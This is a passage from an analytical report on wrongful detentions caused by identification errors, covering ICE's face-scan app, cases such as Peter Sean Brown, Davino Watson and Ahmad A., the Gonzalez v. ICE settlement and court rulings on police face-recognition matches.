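The agent had noticed that the matches were uncertain, but his doubt didn't lead to her release. When asked what justified the arrest, he cited the possible match, her speaking Spanish, and her being with other people who appeared to be noncitizens. Agents might therefore have arrested her without any scan, so it would be wrong to say that the app alone caused her detention, but the false match did give them one more reason.

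Testimony in the case also described a target of eight arrests a day for the team. An agent can still reject a match under such a target, but each release leaves the team one arrest further from meeting it. The target therefore bears on the fourth condition, the consequences of rejecting a match. An agent under a quota could examine a match in good faith and still decide a "maybe" in favour of arrest, much as the punitive bias in ICE's risk scores varied with officers' caseloads.

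In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered agents in Oregon to stop making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they had reason to think that the person was likely to escape before they could get one. The order didn't set a standard for face matches, but it may still help people whom the app misidentifies. Agents have to consider whether the person in front of them is likely to escape, which a database photograph can't show, and doing so gives them a little more time to question the match.

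### Scans that end in release

A scan can also help the person being stopped. One Chicago man, a US citizen carrying no identification, said that agents stopped him in 2025, scanned his face and let him go. Without the scan, they might have taken him to an office to establish who he was.

This benefit doesn't reach every citizen. The app can clear a citizen whose photograph is in the databases, perhaps because they have travelled abroad, but not one whose photograph is missing, who also risks being matched to a stranger. If agents come to expect scans of citizens to confirm their citizenship, they may treat an empty result as suspicious, when it may only mean that the person has never left the country. The man in Chicago also had to submit to a stop and a scan to be cleared.

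Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over the conduct of immigration agents in the state, including their use of the Mobile Fortify app. According to their complaint, the app has performed more than 100,000 scans. At that scale, even a low error rate matters. If everyone scanned had been missing from the databases and the app had returned a stranger 1 time in 1,000, agents would have received about 100 wrong names. The real number could be lower, because many of those people were presumably in the databases, or much higher, because street photographs are often poor.

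## People imprisoned after being taken for someone else

Courts and parliaments have investigated a few wrong identifications much more thoroughly than anyone has examined the two scans of M.J.M.A. in Oregon. In the five cases below, people spent between one day and three and a half years in custody because of the mistake. Only the last case, from ordinary policing, involves face recognition. The others began with a fingerprint search, a name search, a merged police record and a suspicion at a border. These cases are still good evidence about the human decision, because an official had to judge whether information about one person applied to another, as an officer does with a face match. The five cases can't show how often officials get this wrong, because undiscovered mistakes never reach a court.

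### Peter Sean Brown: a mistake ICE had made before

In April 2018, the sheriff's office in Monroe County, Florida, arrested Peter Sean Brown, a US citizen from Philadelphia, for violating his probation. The jail sent his fingerprints to the FBI, and a check against DHS databases then produced a "possible match" with immigration records. These facts come from *Brown v. Ramsay* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

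An ICE officer investigated the match by searching databases, and nobody from ICE interviewed Brown. One of the databases, EARM, records people's past encounters with immigration agents, and ICE always checks it before issuing a detainer. On the first page of Brown's entry, ICE staff had noted that there were two Peter Browns. Peter Davis Brown was a foreigner with a final removal order, and Peter Sean Brown was the man now in jail. They had also noted that ICE confused the two men in 2005, when a detainer kept Peter Sean Brown in custody in New Jersey for nearly a day, and that his photographs and prints "were used in error".

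The officer issued a new detainer anyway, and a supervisor approved it. The form cited a final removal order and biometric confirmation of identity as grounds. A more senior official signed the accompanying deportation warrant, which named "Peter Brown" and left out the middle name, so the papers the jail received lacked the easiest way to tell the two men apart.

The fingerprint software may not have made a mistake. The order doesn't explain why Brown's prints matched, but the note about 2005 suggests that ICE had put his prints in the other man's file. If so, the error was in the record, not the match, and the officer needed to read the note rather than compare the prints again. The system ran an automated fingerprint search followed by a database lookup, and nothing in the order suggests that AI caused the error.

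The jail's own inmate records listed Brown's citizenship and birthplace in several places, along with his valid Florida identity card. Brown sent four written complaints. In reply to one, the jail wrote that the validity of the hold was a matter for him, his lawyer and ICE. He twice called the number listed on the detainer for people who believe they are citizens. One call ended in a loop of recorded messages, and nobody answered the other. His manager told the jail that he was a citizen, and Brown testified that he had repeatedly offered to have his birth certificate sent. The sheriff disputed that he had made these offers but cited no evidence.

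Nobody at the jail asked ICE about any of this, although the jail and ICE were regularly in touch. An ICE official later testified that the agency could have investigated and cancelled the detainer if the jail had called.

On 26 April, a judge ordered Brown's release in the probation case. The jail kept him because of the detainer and handed him to ICE overnight. When he repeated that he was a citizen, deputies sang him the theme from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, whose hero comes from Philadelphia. They also sang "Don't Worry, Be Happy", apparently because they thought he was Jamaican. The next day, ICE agents at a detention centre interviewed him, checked his birth certificate and Florida's driver database, and released him. Brown didn't challenge his three weeks in jail over the probation violation, so the detention in dispute lasted about a day.

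#### "The mistake was ICE's"

Brown sued Sheriff Richard Ramsay in his official capacity, so the claim was against the sheriff's office rather than him personally. The office admitted that it enforced every detainer packet it received and investigated nothing beyond the papers. Its defence was essentially that any mistake was ICE's. It argued that the papers looked valid and that officers may generally rely on what other officers know. It also said that its contract with ICE obliged it to hold Brown.

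In May 2025, Judge Kathleen Williams rejected these arguments and ruled that the sheriff's office had violated the Constitution and falsely imprisoned Brown under Florida law. The contract covered only detainers that the jail accepted, and it didn't prevent anyone from calling ICE. The jail could have refused the detainer, because the federal government can't force a local jail to honour one, so holding Brown was the jail's own decision and the jail was liable for it.

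The ruling still leaves jails a lot of discretion. They can continue to honour detainers, and Williams let the sheriff's office decide how to investigate a claim of citizenship. The office could call ICE, check its own records or search the driver database, but it couldn't "choose to do nothing". The ruling would help a foreigner whom ICE had mistaken for another foreigner less directly, because its closing declaration covers only information that a prisoner is a US citizen.

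The court settled liability but awarded Brown no money. More than seven years after his detention, it ordered both sides to propose a timetable for the remaining steps before trial. The ACLU of Florida, part of Brown's legal team, argues that local officials who accept detainers act "at their own peril", and the ruling supports this. ICE was not a defendant, although the sheriff didn't dispute that the agency had lacked probable cause. The lawsuit therefore put no direct pressure on the office that had ignored its own notes.

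### Davino Watson: another man's father

ICE officers concluded that Davino Watson wasn't a US citizen after mistaking another man with a similar name for his father and opening that man's file. *Watson v. United States* (2017), a judgment of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes the error.

Davino Watson moved from Jamaica to the United States in 1998, when he was 13, to live with his father, Hopeton Ulando Watson. His father became a citizen in 2002, which automatically made Davino one too. In 2007 Davino pleaded guilty to selling cocaine, and while he was in prison ICE investigated whether it could deport him. He told the officers that he was a citizen and gave them his father's and stepmother's names and telephone number. The officers made a note to call but never did. ICE also had a report from his criminal case that gave the same number and described him as a citizen.

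The officers instead searched a database for "Hopeton Watson" and "Clare Watson", the stepmother. They found a Hopeton Livingston Watson and a "Calrie Watson", both born in Jamaica and living near New York. The appeals court thought that the officers might be forgiven for assuming at first that these were the right people, since Hopeton seems an unusual name and "Calrie" could be a typing error. But they missed several signs that this Hopeton was someone else:

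- He had a different middle name.
- He lived in Connecticut rather than New York.
- His file listed no child called Davino.
- He had become a permanent resident three years after Davino did.

The last of these should have settled the matter, because Davino had come to join a father who was already a permanent resident. The officers could also have opened Davino's own 1998 application, which contained an affidavit with his real father's date of birth, immigration number and social security number. None of these matched the file they were using. No AI was involved. The database returned people with similar names, as it should, and the officers chose the wrong one.

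Two supervisors then had a chance to catch the mistake. One did not investigate further before drafting the notice that starts deportation proceedings. The other, in the trial judge's words, "mindlessly signed" it, so the signature did not provide a second check.

ICE took Watson into custody on a detainer in May 2008, and he couldn't find a lawyer until his case reached the appeals court in 2010, according to the National Immigrant Justice Center's *In dissenting opinion, federal judge decries lack of legal representation*. He spent 1,273 days in detention, Clarke reports in *Second Circuit Reverses Judgment in Favor of U.S. Citizen*.

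The wrong file doesn't explain all of that time. Four weeks after ICE detained Watson, the government's Board of Immigration Appeals adopted a new interpretation of the law in another case. Under it, a child of unmarried Jamaican parents could gain citizenship through the father only if the parents later married. Watson's parents never married, so officials refused him a certificate of citizenship, and an immigration judge ordered his deportation. After the first month, he might not have been freed even if officers had checked his real father's file. But if they had checked it at the start, they would probably never have detained him, because he counted as a citizen under the earlier interpretation.

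In 2011, the appeals court asked the board to justify its reasoning, and ICE began to suspect that Watson was a citizen. It released him that November in rural Alabama, where he knew nobody, with no money and no explanation. The board took more than another year to formally end the deportation case, and in 2015 it abandoned the interpretation that had kept him in detention.

Watson sued, and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, held the government liable for false imprisonment, but only for the first 27 days. He awarded $82,500, which Law & Crime calls "measly". Weinstein also wrote that Watson deserved a letter of apology, which the court had no power to order, according to WGBH's *U.S. Citizen Who Was Held By ICE For 3 Years Denied Compensation* (2017). Courthouse News (2017) reports that he thought a lawyer would probably have got Watson released almost immediately.

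In July 2017, the appeals court took the award away by two votes to one because Watson had claimed too late. The two-year limit had started by November 2008, when the immigration judge ordered his deportation, so it ran out about a year before ICE let him go. The majority accepted that the government had "botched the investigation" but rejected Watson's other claims too, partly because New York law doesn't recognise a claim for negligent investigation. Weinstein had already dismissed separate claims under the Constitution, and Watson didn't appeal against that decision. Neither the government nor any of its officers had to pay him for the three and a half years he was detained.

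### Ahmad A.: two records merged into one

Ahmad A., a 26-year-old Syrian whose first name also appears as Amad and Amed in German records, went to prison in 2018 on warrants for a man from Mali. The parliament of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where this happened, held an inquiry. The most critical account is *PUA III* (2022), the minority report by the opposition Social Democrats and Greens (SPD / Bündnis 90/Die Grünen). Its judgments of ministers are partisan, and the governing parties adopted a different assessment, but its account of events relies largely on testimony and official files.

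On 4 July 2018, someone using the login of a police data clerk in the district of Siegen-Wittgenstein merged Ahmad's record with that of Amedy G., a Malian. The men had similar first names, and both records contained the birth date 1 January 1992. The inquiry never established why the records were merged. The clerk testified that she merged records only on instruction, and that when she had questioned such instructions, she was told her job was just to enter data. Her superiors and colleagues denied giving her any such instructions.

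The state police database, ViVA, also had a search function that could show an officer a different person if only two personal details overlapped, which may have contributed to the merger. In February 2018, a police officer in Kleve had warned the state's criminal police office that the function was confusing and could lead to unlawful action against the wrong person, but the warning had no visible effect.

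After the merger, Amedy G.'s two arrest warrants from Hamburg appeared in Ahmad's record. The federal police database, INPOL, still had separate records for the two men, so an officer who searched both systems could see the discrepancy.

A detective in Krefeld looked Ahmad up on the morning of 4 July because he had travelled without a ticket, and found no warrants. When she searched again the next day, she found warrants and several new aliases, some with a birthplace in Mali. She wrote to colleagues that it now looked silly that she had let him go. She told the inquiry that the birthplaces hadn't puzzled her because she had come across someone who gave several countries of birth. Her email suggests that the missed arrest worried her more than the contradictions in the record.

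#### From the police station to prison

Police detained Ahmad at a lake near Geldern on 6 July, after a dispute with four women. Three officers thought he resembled a police sketch of a rape suspect. The alleged victim turned out to have invented the rape, so the sketch did not show a real person.

At the station, officers searched the databases for more than five hours. They ran 25 combined searches of ViVA and INPOL, and prosecutors later concluded that at least three officers had noticed the conflicting results. The officers discussed the discrepancy and jailed him anyway. They had, or could easily have found, strong evidence that he was the wrong man:

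- The warrants they printed were for Amedy G., born in Timbuktu. One gave his nationality as Malian and the other as German.
- Their 14-page printout of the merged record described the same man as both light-skinned and black.
- A search for Amedy G.'s surname in INPOL would have led to photographs of a black man within a few clicks, but nobody ran one.

They also didn't call the prosecutors in Hamburg who had issued the warrants. The state database, ViVA, held no photograph of either man, so officers who relied on it alone had no faces to compare.

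The rules required prison staff to check again, at admission, that a prisoner was the person in the papers. At Geldern prison, the shift leader noticed that the warrant and the police form had different names on them. He told the inquiry that he had done basically nothing about it. Four days later, Ahmad was transferred to the prison in Kleve, where staff also failed to pursue the discrepancy.

#### Three more chances to release him

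The clearest warning came from prosecutors in Braunschweig, in another state, who were also looking for Amedy G. On 27 July, one of their office staff noticed that the man in custody had been born in Aleppo. A prosecutor called the police in Kleve and recorded afterwards that the two men were not the same person. The detective she spoke to then searched INPOL for both names and found separate records, with photographs available for each man. According to the minority report, he took no further action.

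An automatic error message had also flagged the merger, because the state and federal databases no longer agreed. On 23 August, an employee in the state's data unit responded by correctly separating the two records. She didn't check whether the wrong record had put anyone in prison, and her unit didn't normally look into such connections. Ahmad remained in prison after the data were corrected.

In early September, he told the prison psychologist that he had never been to Hamburg and had come to Germany only in March 2016. The thefts behind the warrants dated from 2015. He also pointed to Amedy G.'s name on the list of his supposed aliases and said he had never heard it. The psychologist wrote much of this down but took it as a refusal to accept the verdict and did nothing to check it. Immigration records would have shown his date of arrival, which alone could have cleared him.

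Ahmad had spent 73 days in custody when a fire broke out in his cell on 17 September. The evidence suggests he started it, but nobody knows why. He used the intercom during the fire. An officer answered, heard no reply and ended the call after nine seconds. The justice minister at first told parliament that Ahmad hadn't used the intercom, and the call became known only after the manufacturer reconstructed the intercom's data. Ahmad died twelve days after the fire, as Pesch (2018) reports in *Verwechslung mit Todesfolge*.

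The police discovered the mistake on or soon after 26 September, when prosecutors in Hamburg asked whether they had the right man. Three officers searched for both men in both databases, compared the photographs and quickly saw that they did not. Any of the officers at Geldern could have done the same in July. A person made the original error and police spread it through ordinary database lookups, without any use of AI.

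The interior minister, Herbert Reul, apologised to the family and admitted "grave procedural mistakes", according to DW's *NRW apologizes for death of jailed Syrian* (2018). However, prosecutors didn't open a case against the psychologist, because they couldn't prove she had knowingly accepted an unlawful detention. The last investigation of a police officer ended without charges in 2021, as Laurin (2021) reports in *Fahrlässig im Dienst*.

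### Khaled El-Masri: handed over at the border

The usual explanation for the detention of Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese origin, is that officials confused him with a suspected al-Qaeda associate of almost the same name. In *El-Masri v the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), he complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Macedonian police arrested him in December 2003 and locked him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days. They questioned him about terrorism and then handed him to CIA agents, who flew him, blindfolded and chained, to Afghanistan. He was detained there until May 2004 and said that interrogators beat and threatened him.

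This case differs in kind from the others because the officials weren't following an ordinary procedure for checking a match, and nothing suggests that AI or even a formal database match was involved. But Macedonian officials had more than three weeks before the handover to ask Germany who he was, so lack of time can hardly explain the mistake.

The US apparently acknowledged its mistake in El-Masri's case. The European Court of Human Rights referred to press reports that the US ambassador had told German authorities that the CIA had wrongly imprisoned him, according to a summary of the judgment in *El-Masri v The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*.

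In December 2012, the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for Khaled El-Masri's torture and ill-treatment, both in the country and after the handover, as the Council of Europe's *ECHR rendition judgment* (2012) records. It awarded him €60,000. According to REDRESS's *Khaled El-Masri v Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*, the court also found that Macedonia's own investigation couldn't have identified those responsible. The United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court couldn't hold it liable for what the CIA did. Macedonia was responsible for the whole detention, most of which he spent in CIA custody, because its officials had handed him over.

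### Angela Lipps: a face match in a police case

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent about six months in jail after a false face match. Hers is the only one of the five cases that began with AI. Her lawsuit, which McConvey reported in September 2026, is still at an early stage, and her account of the police work remains an allegation.

If the complaint is right, her case differs from Brown's and Ahmad A.'s. Officials in those cases had contrary evidence in their own files, whereas the police in North Dakota allegedly never looked for evidence beyond the match. A court would presumably ask what the police did to find out where she was at the time of the crime.

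### Where the checks failed

| Person | Source of the error | Where the human check failed | Time in custody because of the error | Who corrected it | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Sean Brown | Fingerprint search and database lookup; no known AI role | ICE overlooked its notes on the same mix-up; the jail made no enquiries | About a day | ICE agents who interviewed him | Sheriff's office liable; damages left open in May 2025 |
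| Davino Watson | Database lookup by name; no AI | Officers chose the wrong father; a supervisor signed without checking | 1,273 days, partly because of a legal ruling | ICE and the immigration appeals board, after a court's questions | $82,500 award lost on appeal |
| Ahmad A. | Human merger of two records, then database lookups; no AI | Police saw conflicting records and jailed him; prison staff and a detective didn't act on warnings | 73 days up to the fire | Police, after a query from Hamburg | Ministerial apology; no charges against police |
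| Khaled El-Masri | Human suspicion, apparently over a name; no known AI role | Macedonian police handed him to the CIA | About five months | Apparently US officials | Macedonia liable; €60,000 |
| Angela Lipps | AI face recognition | Police allegedly sought no corroboration | About six months | Not yet established in court | Lawsuit pending |

In the three best-documented cases, Brown, Watson and Ahmad A., officials needed to read a note, call a telephone number or search for a second name, not to be good at comparing faces. The laboratory experiments measured whether people notice that two photographs show different people. But at Geldern, several officers noticed the discrepancy and still jailed the man, so training staff only to spot differences would leave much of this problem unsolved. In many other cases, an officer may have noticed a discrepancy and released the person the same day,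 but those cases rarely lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry.

Involving many officers didn't help much either. According to the minority report, more than 20 police and prison officers could have prevented or ended Ahmad A.'s detention. If each of 20 officers had an independent 30% chance of catching the mistake, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. They all missed it, which suggests that their chances were much lower or, more likely, that they weren't independent. Prison officers may have assumed that the police had checked the warrant, and police officers may have assumed that the database was right.

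The people who found the mistakes had mostly set out to check the prisoner's identity rather than the grounds for holding him. Officers at Geldern wanted to know whether there was a warrant, and the merged record correctly showed one. The three officers who solved the case in September looked up both Ahmad A. and Amedy G. because they wanted to know whether the two were the same man. The ICE agents who released Brown asked who he was, whereas his jailers had asked whether the detainer was valid on its face.

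The prisoners' own protests achieved much less. Officials hear many false denials, so they understandably give little weight to a prisoner who merely claims to be the wrong person. But Brown offered a birth certificate, Watson a telephone number and Ahmad A. the month he arrived in Germany. An official could have checked each of these in perhaps a few minutes. A rule that someone must check any such detail and record the result would have given all three a real chance of early release, whatever system had produced the match.

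In these cases, the only court-imposed liability that lasted fell on the sheriff's office in Florida and the Macedonian state, which had physically held the person and handed them over. The ICE officer who linked Brown to another man's removal order wasn't a defendant, and no court held any of the officers who made the mistakes about Watson or Ahmad A. personally liable.

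## Whether a match alone can justify detention

An officer's decision protects people from a wrong match only if the law requires more than the match. If a match is enough by itself, an officer who accepts it without checking has still detained the person lawfully. American courts haven't settled whether a match is enough. In *Gonzalez v. ICE*, the class action that led to independent reviews of some detainers, judges spent years considering whether ICE's databases were reliable enough to justify detention, but the case ended without an answer. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police need more than an AI match to arrest someone.

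### How probable cause applies to a match

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, so an officer who arrests someone generally needs probable cause. Courts describe probable cause as reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a prudent person to believe there are grounds for the arrest. In an immigration case, the information has to indicate that the person is not a citizen and is removable.

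This is a fairly low standard, since the officer doesn't have to think the grounds are more likely than not to exist. An alert that is right half the time, as in the earlier example of a camera with a long watchlist, might be enough if a court considered only the odds. But courts refuse to express probable cause as a percentage and look at all the circumstances together, so nobody can say exactly how unreliable a match would have to be to fall short of the standard.

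The argument about matches has five steps:

1. Holding a prisoner past their release because of a detainer is a seizure, so it needs probable cause.
2. A match is evidence, and officers may rely on a computer database to establish probable cause.
3. If the database is the only evidence, the detention is lawful only if the database is reliable.
4. When an agency searches several databases, what matters is how reliable they are together, because one may correct another's mistakes.
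5. A match with no other evidence is therefore enough if the whole system is reliable, and not enough if it isn't.

Most of this reasoning comes from *Gerardo Gonzalez v. ICE* (2020), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court cited databases that had failed the test. In 1994, it had ruled against immigration agents who relied on an index with no entries from before 1983, which left out millions of people in the country lawfully. In Oklahoma, another appeals court rejected an arrest warrant for unpaid parking tickets because the computer check showed only who owned the car on the day of the check. In both cases the computer may have returned its records correctly, but the officials inferred too much from them.

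Passing a match from one official to another doesn't make it stronger evidence. Two other appeals courts have suggested that a jail can rely on what the ICE officer knew, even if the jailer doesn't know the details. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that the jail can do this only if the ICE officer had probable cause.

The fourth step makes it very hard for a detained person to win. To show that the whole system is unreliable, they need to know how often it has wrongly matched other people, and usually only the agency has that information.

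### Gonzalez v. ICE

Los Angeles police arrested Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen, in December 2012. An ICE agent ran his name through databases, one of which listed his birthplace as Mexico. The agent found no record that Gonzalez had entered the country lawfully, concluded that he was removable and issued a detainer. But someone who has been a citizen since birth may have no immigration record, so the missing record was weak evidence that he was removable.

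In May 2013, Gonzalez became eligible for release on bail of $95,000. The jail complied with every detainer as a matter of policy, so it would have held him for up to five more days even if he had paid. He sued on 19 June instead, and the government cancelled the detainer within hours. The jail was holding a second plaintiff, Simon Chinivizyan, a citizen born in Uzbekistan, only because of a detainer.

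#### From a fingerprint to a detainer

The case concerned the ICE office in southern California that issues detainers for most states after hours. By the time of the appeal, its process was largely automatic. When police booked someone, their fingerprints went to the FBI and to a DHS database called IDENT, which held more than 237 million identities. A match in IDENT triggered a search of other databases and produced a summary of the person's history and immigration status. A contractor's analyst reviewed the summary and made a recommendation, and an ICE officer decided whether to issue the detainer. The office's agents did not investigate beyond the databases.

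Automation greatly increased the number of detainers. ICE issued about 600 a month in the 2005 financial year and more than 26,000 a month by the end of 2011. The Ninth Circuit described IDENT as a very accurate source of fingerprint matches. The dispute was therefore mainly about how officials then inferred a person's citizenship and immigration status from the records attached to the prints.

#### The findings of 2019

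After a seven-day trial in May 2019, Judge André Birotte found that ICE was relying on "inaccurate, incomplete, and error-filled databases" and banned it from using database searches alone to issue the detainers covered by the case.

According to his ruling, the office issued 12,797 detainers between May 2015 and February 2016. ICE later lifted 771 of them, about 6%, because the people were US citizens or otherwise not removable. Forty-two of those people were citizens, about 1 in 305 of everyone who received a detainer.

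These figures include only the mistakes that ICE discovered, so the true rate could be higher, and the two sides disputed how to calculate it. The rate may also have changed, because the office later searched more databases. If the rate had still been 6% in the 2019 financial year, when the office issued nearly 50,000 detainers, about 3,000 of them would have been wrong. Not all of those people would have entered immigration detention, since evidence at the trial indicated that ICE never collected up to 80% of the people it issued detainers for. But a jail could still have held them longer while it waited for ICE.

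Probable cause may do little to protect people from rare errors. The standard doesn't even require that a match be "more likely than not" correct, so a system with a 6% error rate would seem to meet it easily. At this volume, such a system could still lead jails to hold thousands of people whom ICE had no right to detain.

#### The appeal

In September 2020, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban and sent the question back to Birotte because of three errors:

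- He had identified sixteen databases that ICE used but made findings about the reliability of only six.
- He had treated the databases as unreliable because nobody designed them to show probable cause. The appeals court held that a database can be reliable for a purpose its designers didn't have in mind.
- He had not analysed how often the databases together led ICE to issue detainers without trustworthy evidence. He had reported the 771 lifted detainers but hadn't turned them into an error rate or explained what they showed.

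The court didn't find that the databases were reliable, and added that Birotte might eventually "be proven correct" about them. It also didn't specify what error rate would be too high. It wrote that the system would be unreliable if ICE "routinely" issued detainers without trustworthy evidence, which leaves open whether 6% is routine.

The plaintiffs won on a different point. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court decided that when police arrest someone for a crime without a warrant, a neutral official must promptly review whether they had probable cause. Birotte's predecessor in the case had ruled that this didn't apply to civil immigration detention. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, partly because immigration officers can mistake citizens for foreigners. There is also less reason to rely on an officer's quick judgement once someone is detained. The review should generally happen within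 48 hours, and an immigration judge can do it instead of a federal judge.

The ruling may not help a traveller stopped at an airport or land crossing. The court distinguished an earlier case about detention at the border, in which it had accepted that different procedures might be necessary. It saw no such reason for delay when the person was already in a local jail.

Birotte never reconsidered the databases. He paused the case in October 2021 so the two sides could negotiate, and they settled in November 2024. Whether a search of ICE's databases is enough to justify detention therefore remains undecided.

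### What the neutral reviewer sees

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) lets ICE keep issuing detainers from database searches but requires an official outside ICE to review them. The reviewers work at DHS headquarters, and ICE has no say in hiring, supervising or dismissing them. They must be senior civil servants, preferably with a law degree and experience as a judge. The process works as follows:

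1. An ICE officer searches eleven listed databases. If there are signs that the person was born in California before 1996, the officer also checks an index of births there.
2. The officer writes a statement explaining why the person appears to be a removable noncitizen and naming the sources used.
3. The reviewer receives the statement, the detainer and the results of every search, including those that found nothing.
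4. The reviewer agrees or disagrees that there is probable cause. The deadline is usually 48 hours after ICE issues the detainer, including weekends.
5. If the reviewer disagrees or misses the deadline, ICE must tell the jail within three hours not to rely on the detainer, and must then cancel it.

The last step is unusually favourable to the prisoner because the detainer normally ends if the reviewer does nothing. In most of the cases described so far, an official's inaction allowed the detention to continue. However, if ICE has already taken custody of someone the law requires it to detain, that person stays in custody even if the reviewer misses the deadline. ICE can also ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to overrule a reviewer, although the agreement expects this to be "exceptionally rare".

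The reviewer adds a real check, unlike a supervisor who signs without reading, as in Davino Watson's case. ICE can't get the reviewer to agree by leaving out a search result that favours the prisoner. Reviewers are also trained in citizenship law and the known gaps in each database, so they may notice when an officer has inferred too much from an old or missing record.

But a reviewer who has only database results has little chance of catching an error in the databases themselves. The required documents don't include the photographs or fingerprints behind the match. If a clerk has filed a prisoner's prints under another man's name, every database that uses that file may repeat the mistake, and the results will appear to support each other. The reviewer also learns ICE's conclusion before reaching their own, and in the laboratory experiments that order made people more likely to agree. The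 review is therefore a weak check of who the prisoner is, even though it checks ICE's reasoning fairly independently.

#### When ICE has to look beyond the databases

Another part of the settlement may do more to catch mistaken identity. In some cases, ICE can't issue a detainer from a database search until it has interviewed the person or read their immigration file. These include cases in which:

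- the person's fingerprints have no match in IDENT
- DHS databases conflict about whether the person is a US citizen
- the databases indicate that the person has served in the US military
- the person became a permanent resident as a child, and ICE can't confirm from the databases who both parents are and that neither became a citizen before the person turned 18
- the jail is willing to arrange an interview by telephone or video.

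The rule about parents addresses the kind of mistake ICE made with Watson. The rule about telephone interviews could apply to many more people, because it depends on the jail's cooperation rather than on a warning sign in the databases. An interview lets the prisoner give details that no database contains, such as a parent's telephone number. But ICE can read the file instead, and if the file is wrong, reading it more carefully may not help.

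None of this would have protected Peter Sean Brown, because ICE's detainer for him cited another man's removal order, and the settlement excludes detainers that cite removal orders.

#### Compliance since 2025

The settlement lasts five years from March 2025. It initially allowed ICE to operate without reviewers as long as it stopped issuing the detainers they would have reviewed. ICE says the reviews have now begun.

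It is harder to establish how well the reviews work. Every six months, the government must send the plaintiffs' lawyers a spreadsheet that shows when the reviewer decided on each detainer, whether the reviewer agreed with ICE, and whether the Secretary overruled the reviewer. These reports do not go to the public. If reviewers reject far fewer than 6% of detainers, ICE's work may have improved since 2016 or the reviewers may be missing mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, the lawyers would need to know how many detainers ICE cancelled after a reviewer had approved them.

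### Two rulings on police face matches

Courts have considered face matches more directly in policing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

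On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also refused to grant the detective immunity at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Meredith hasn't found that Kilmer relied on the match alone.

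One allegation resembles the two scans in Oregon that gave M.J.M.A. two different names. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), the software matched the bank's image both to an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to another man's Facebook profile. The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. If the allegation is true, the search gave Kilmer a reason to doubt the match, since at least one of the two men was innocent.

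Meredith's approach is much easier for a wrongly matched person to use than the one in *Gonzalez*. Osorio needs to show that the detective had no other evidence, but he doesn't need to know how often the software is wrong. An agency could object that the rule ignores accuracy. A good fingerprint match may be stronger evidence than a witness's memory, and the best face recognition is now very accurate too. It would be odd to reject excellent evidence because it is the only evidence, while accepting two pieces of poor evidence together. The objection is weaker for face searches, because a high success rate for people in a database is weak evidence that someone outside it is at low risk of a wrong match.

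#### Porcha Woodruff and the line-up

In *Woodruff v. Oliver*, a Detroit police officer won a lawsuit brought by Porcha Woodruff over her arrest for a carjacking. Police had run video from a petrol station through face recognition and put a file photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her out. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that she was eight months pregnant when police arrested her and that she spent 10 hours in jail.

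Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit on 5 August 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), she concluded that Woodruff hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer also wasn't immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said that the police should have investigated further and that she would appeal.

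The two rulings don't contradict each other, because Osorio alleges that the detective had only a match, whereas the officer in Detroit had a match and a witness. Neither ruling binds the other judge, but appeals from both courts go to the same federal appeals court, which could set a rule for both states.

The witness's identification was weaker evidence than it might seem, because the software had already picked Woodruff for her resemblance to the woman in the video. A witness who remembers the culprit's face will probably find that a lookalike fits better than the other people in the line-up, and so can make the same mistake as the software.

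Suppose that a match has a 50% chance of being right, and that witnesses at a line-up pick the real culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If a witness picks the suspect, the chance that police have the right person rises from 50% to 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). But if witnesses would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick raises the chance only to 60% (0.6 ÷ 1.0) when the match is to a lookalike or the culprit. The line-up still provides some evidence, but much less than an officer might think.

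A border officer who compares a traveller with the matched photograph is in a similar position to the witness, because the software selected the photograph for its resemblance to the traveller. To judge whether a piece of evidence corroborates the match, the officer can ask how likely that evidence would be if the match were wrong. A wrongly matched farmworker in Oregon might well speak Spanish, so speaking Spanish adds almost no support for the match. The farmworker's fingerprints would very probably not match the wanted person's, so a fingerprint match would add a great deal of support, provided that the prints are in the right file.

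#### What the officer leaves out

Corroboration also has to include evidence against the match. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. In a pending Florida lawsuit, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) similarly alleges that an officer left important evidence in a man's favour out of a warrant application. According to the complaint, face recognition software had included the man, Dillon, in a list of possible matches to a suspect on grainy footage from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, and the officer treated this as a near-certain identification.

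A judge who sees only the evidence for a match can't protect the person much better than a second officer who sees only the match. The *Gonzalez* settlement deals with this problem quite well, at least for database results, because it requires ICE to send all of them to the reviewer.

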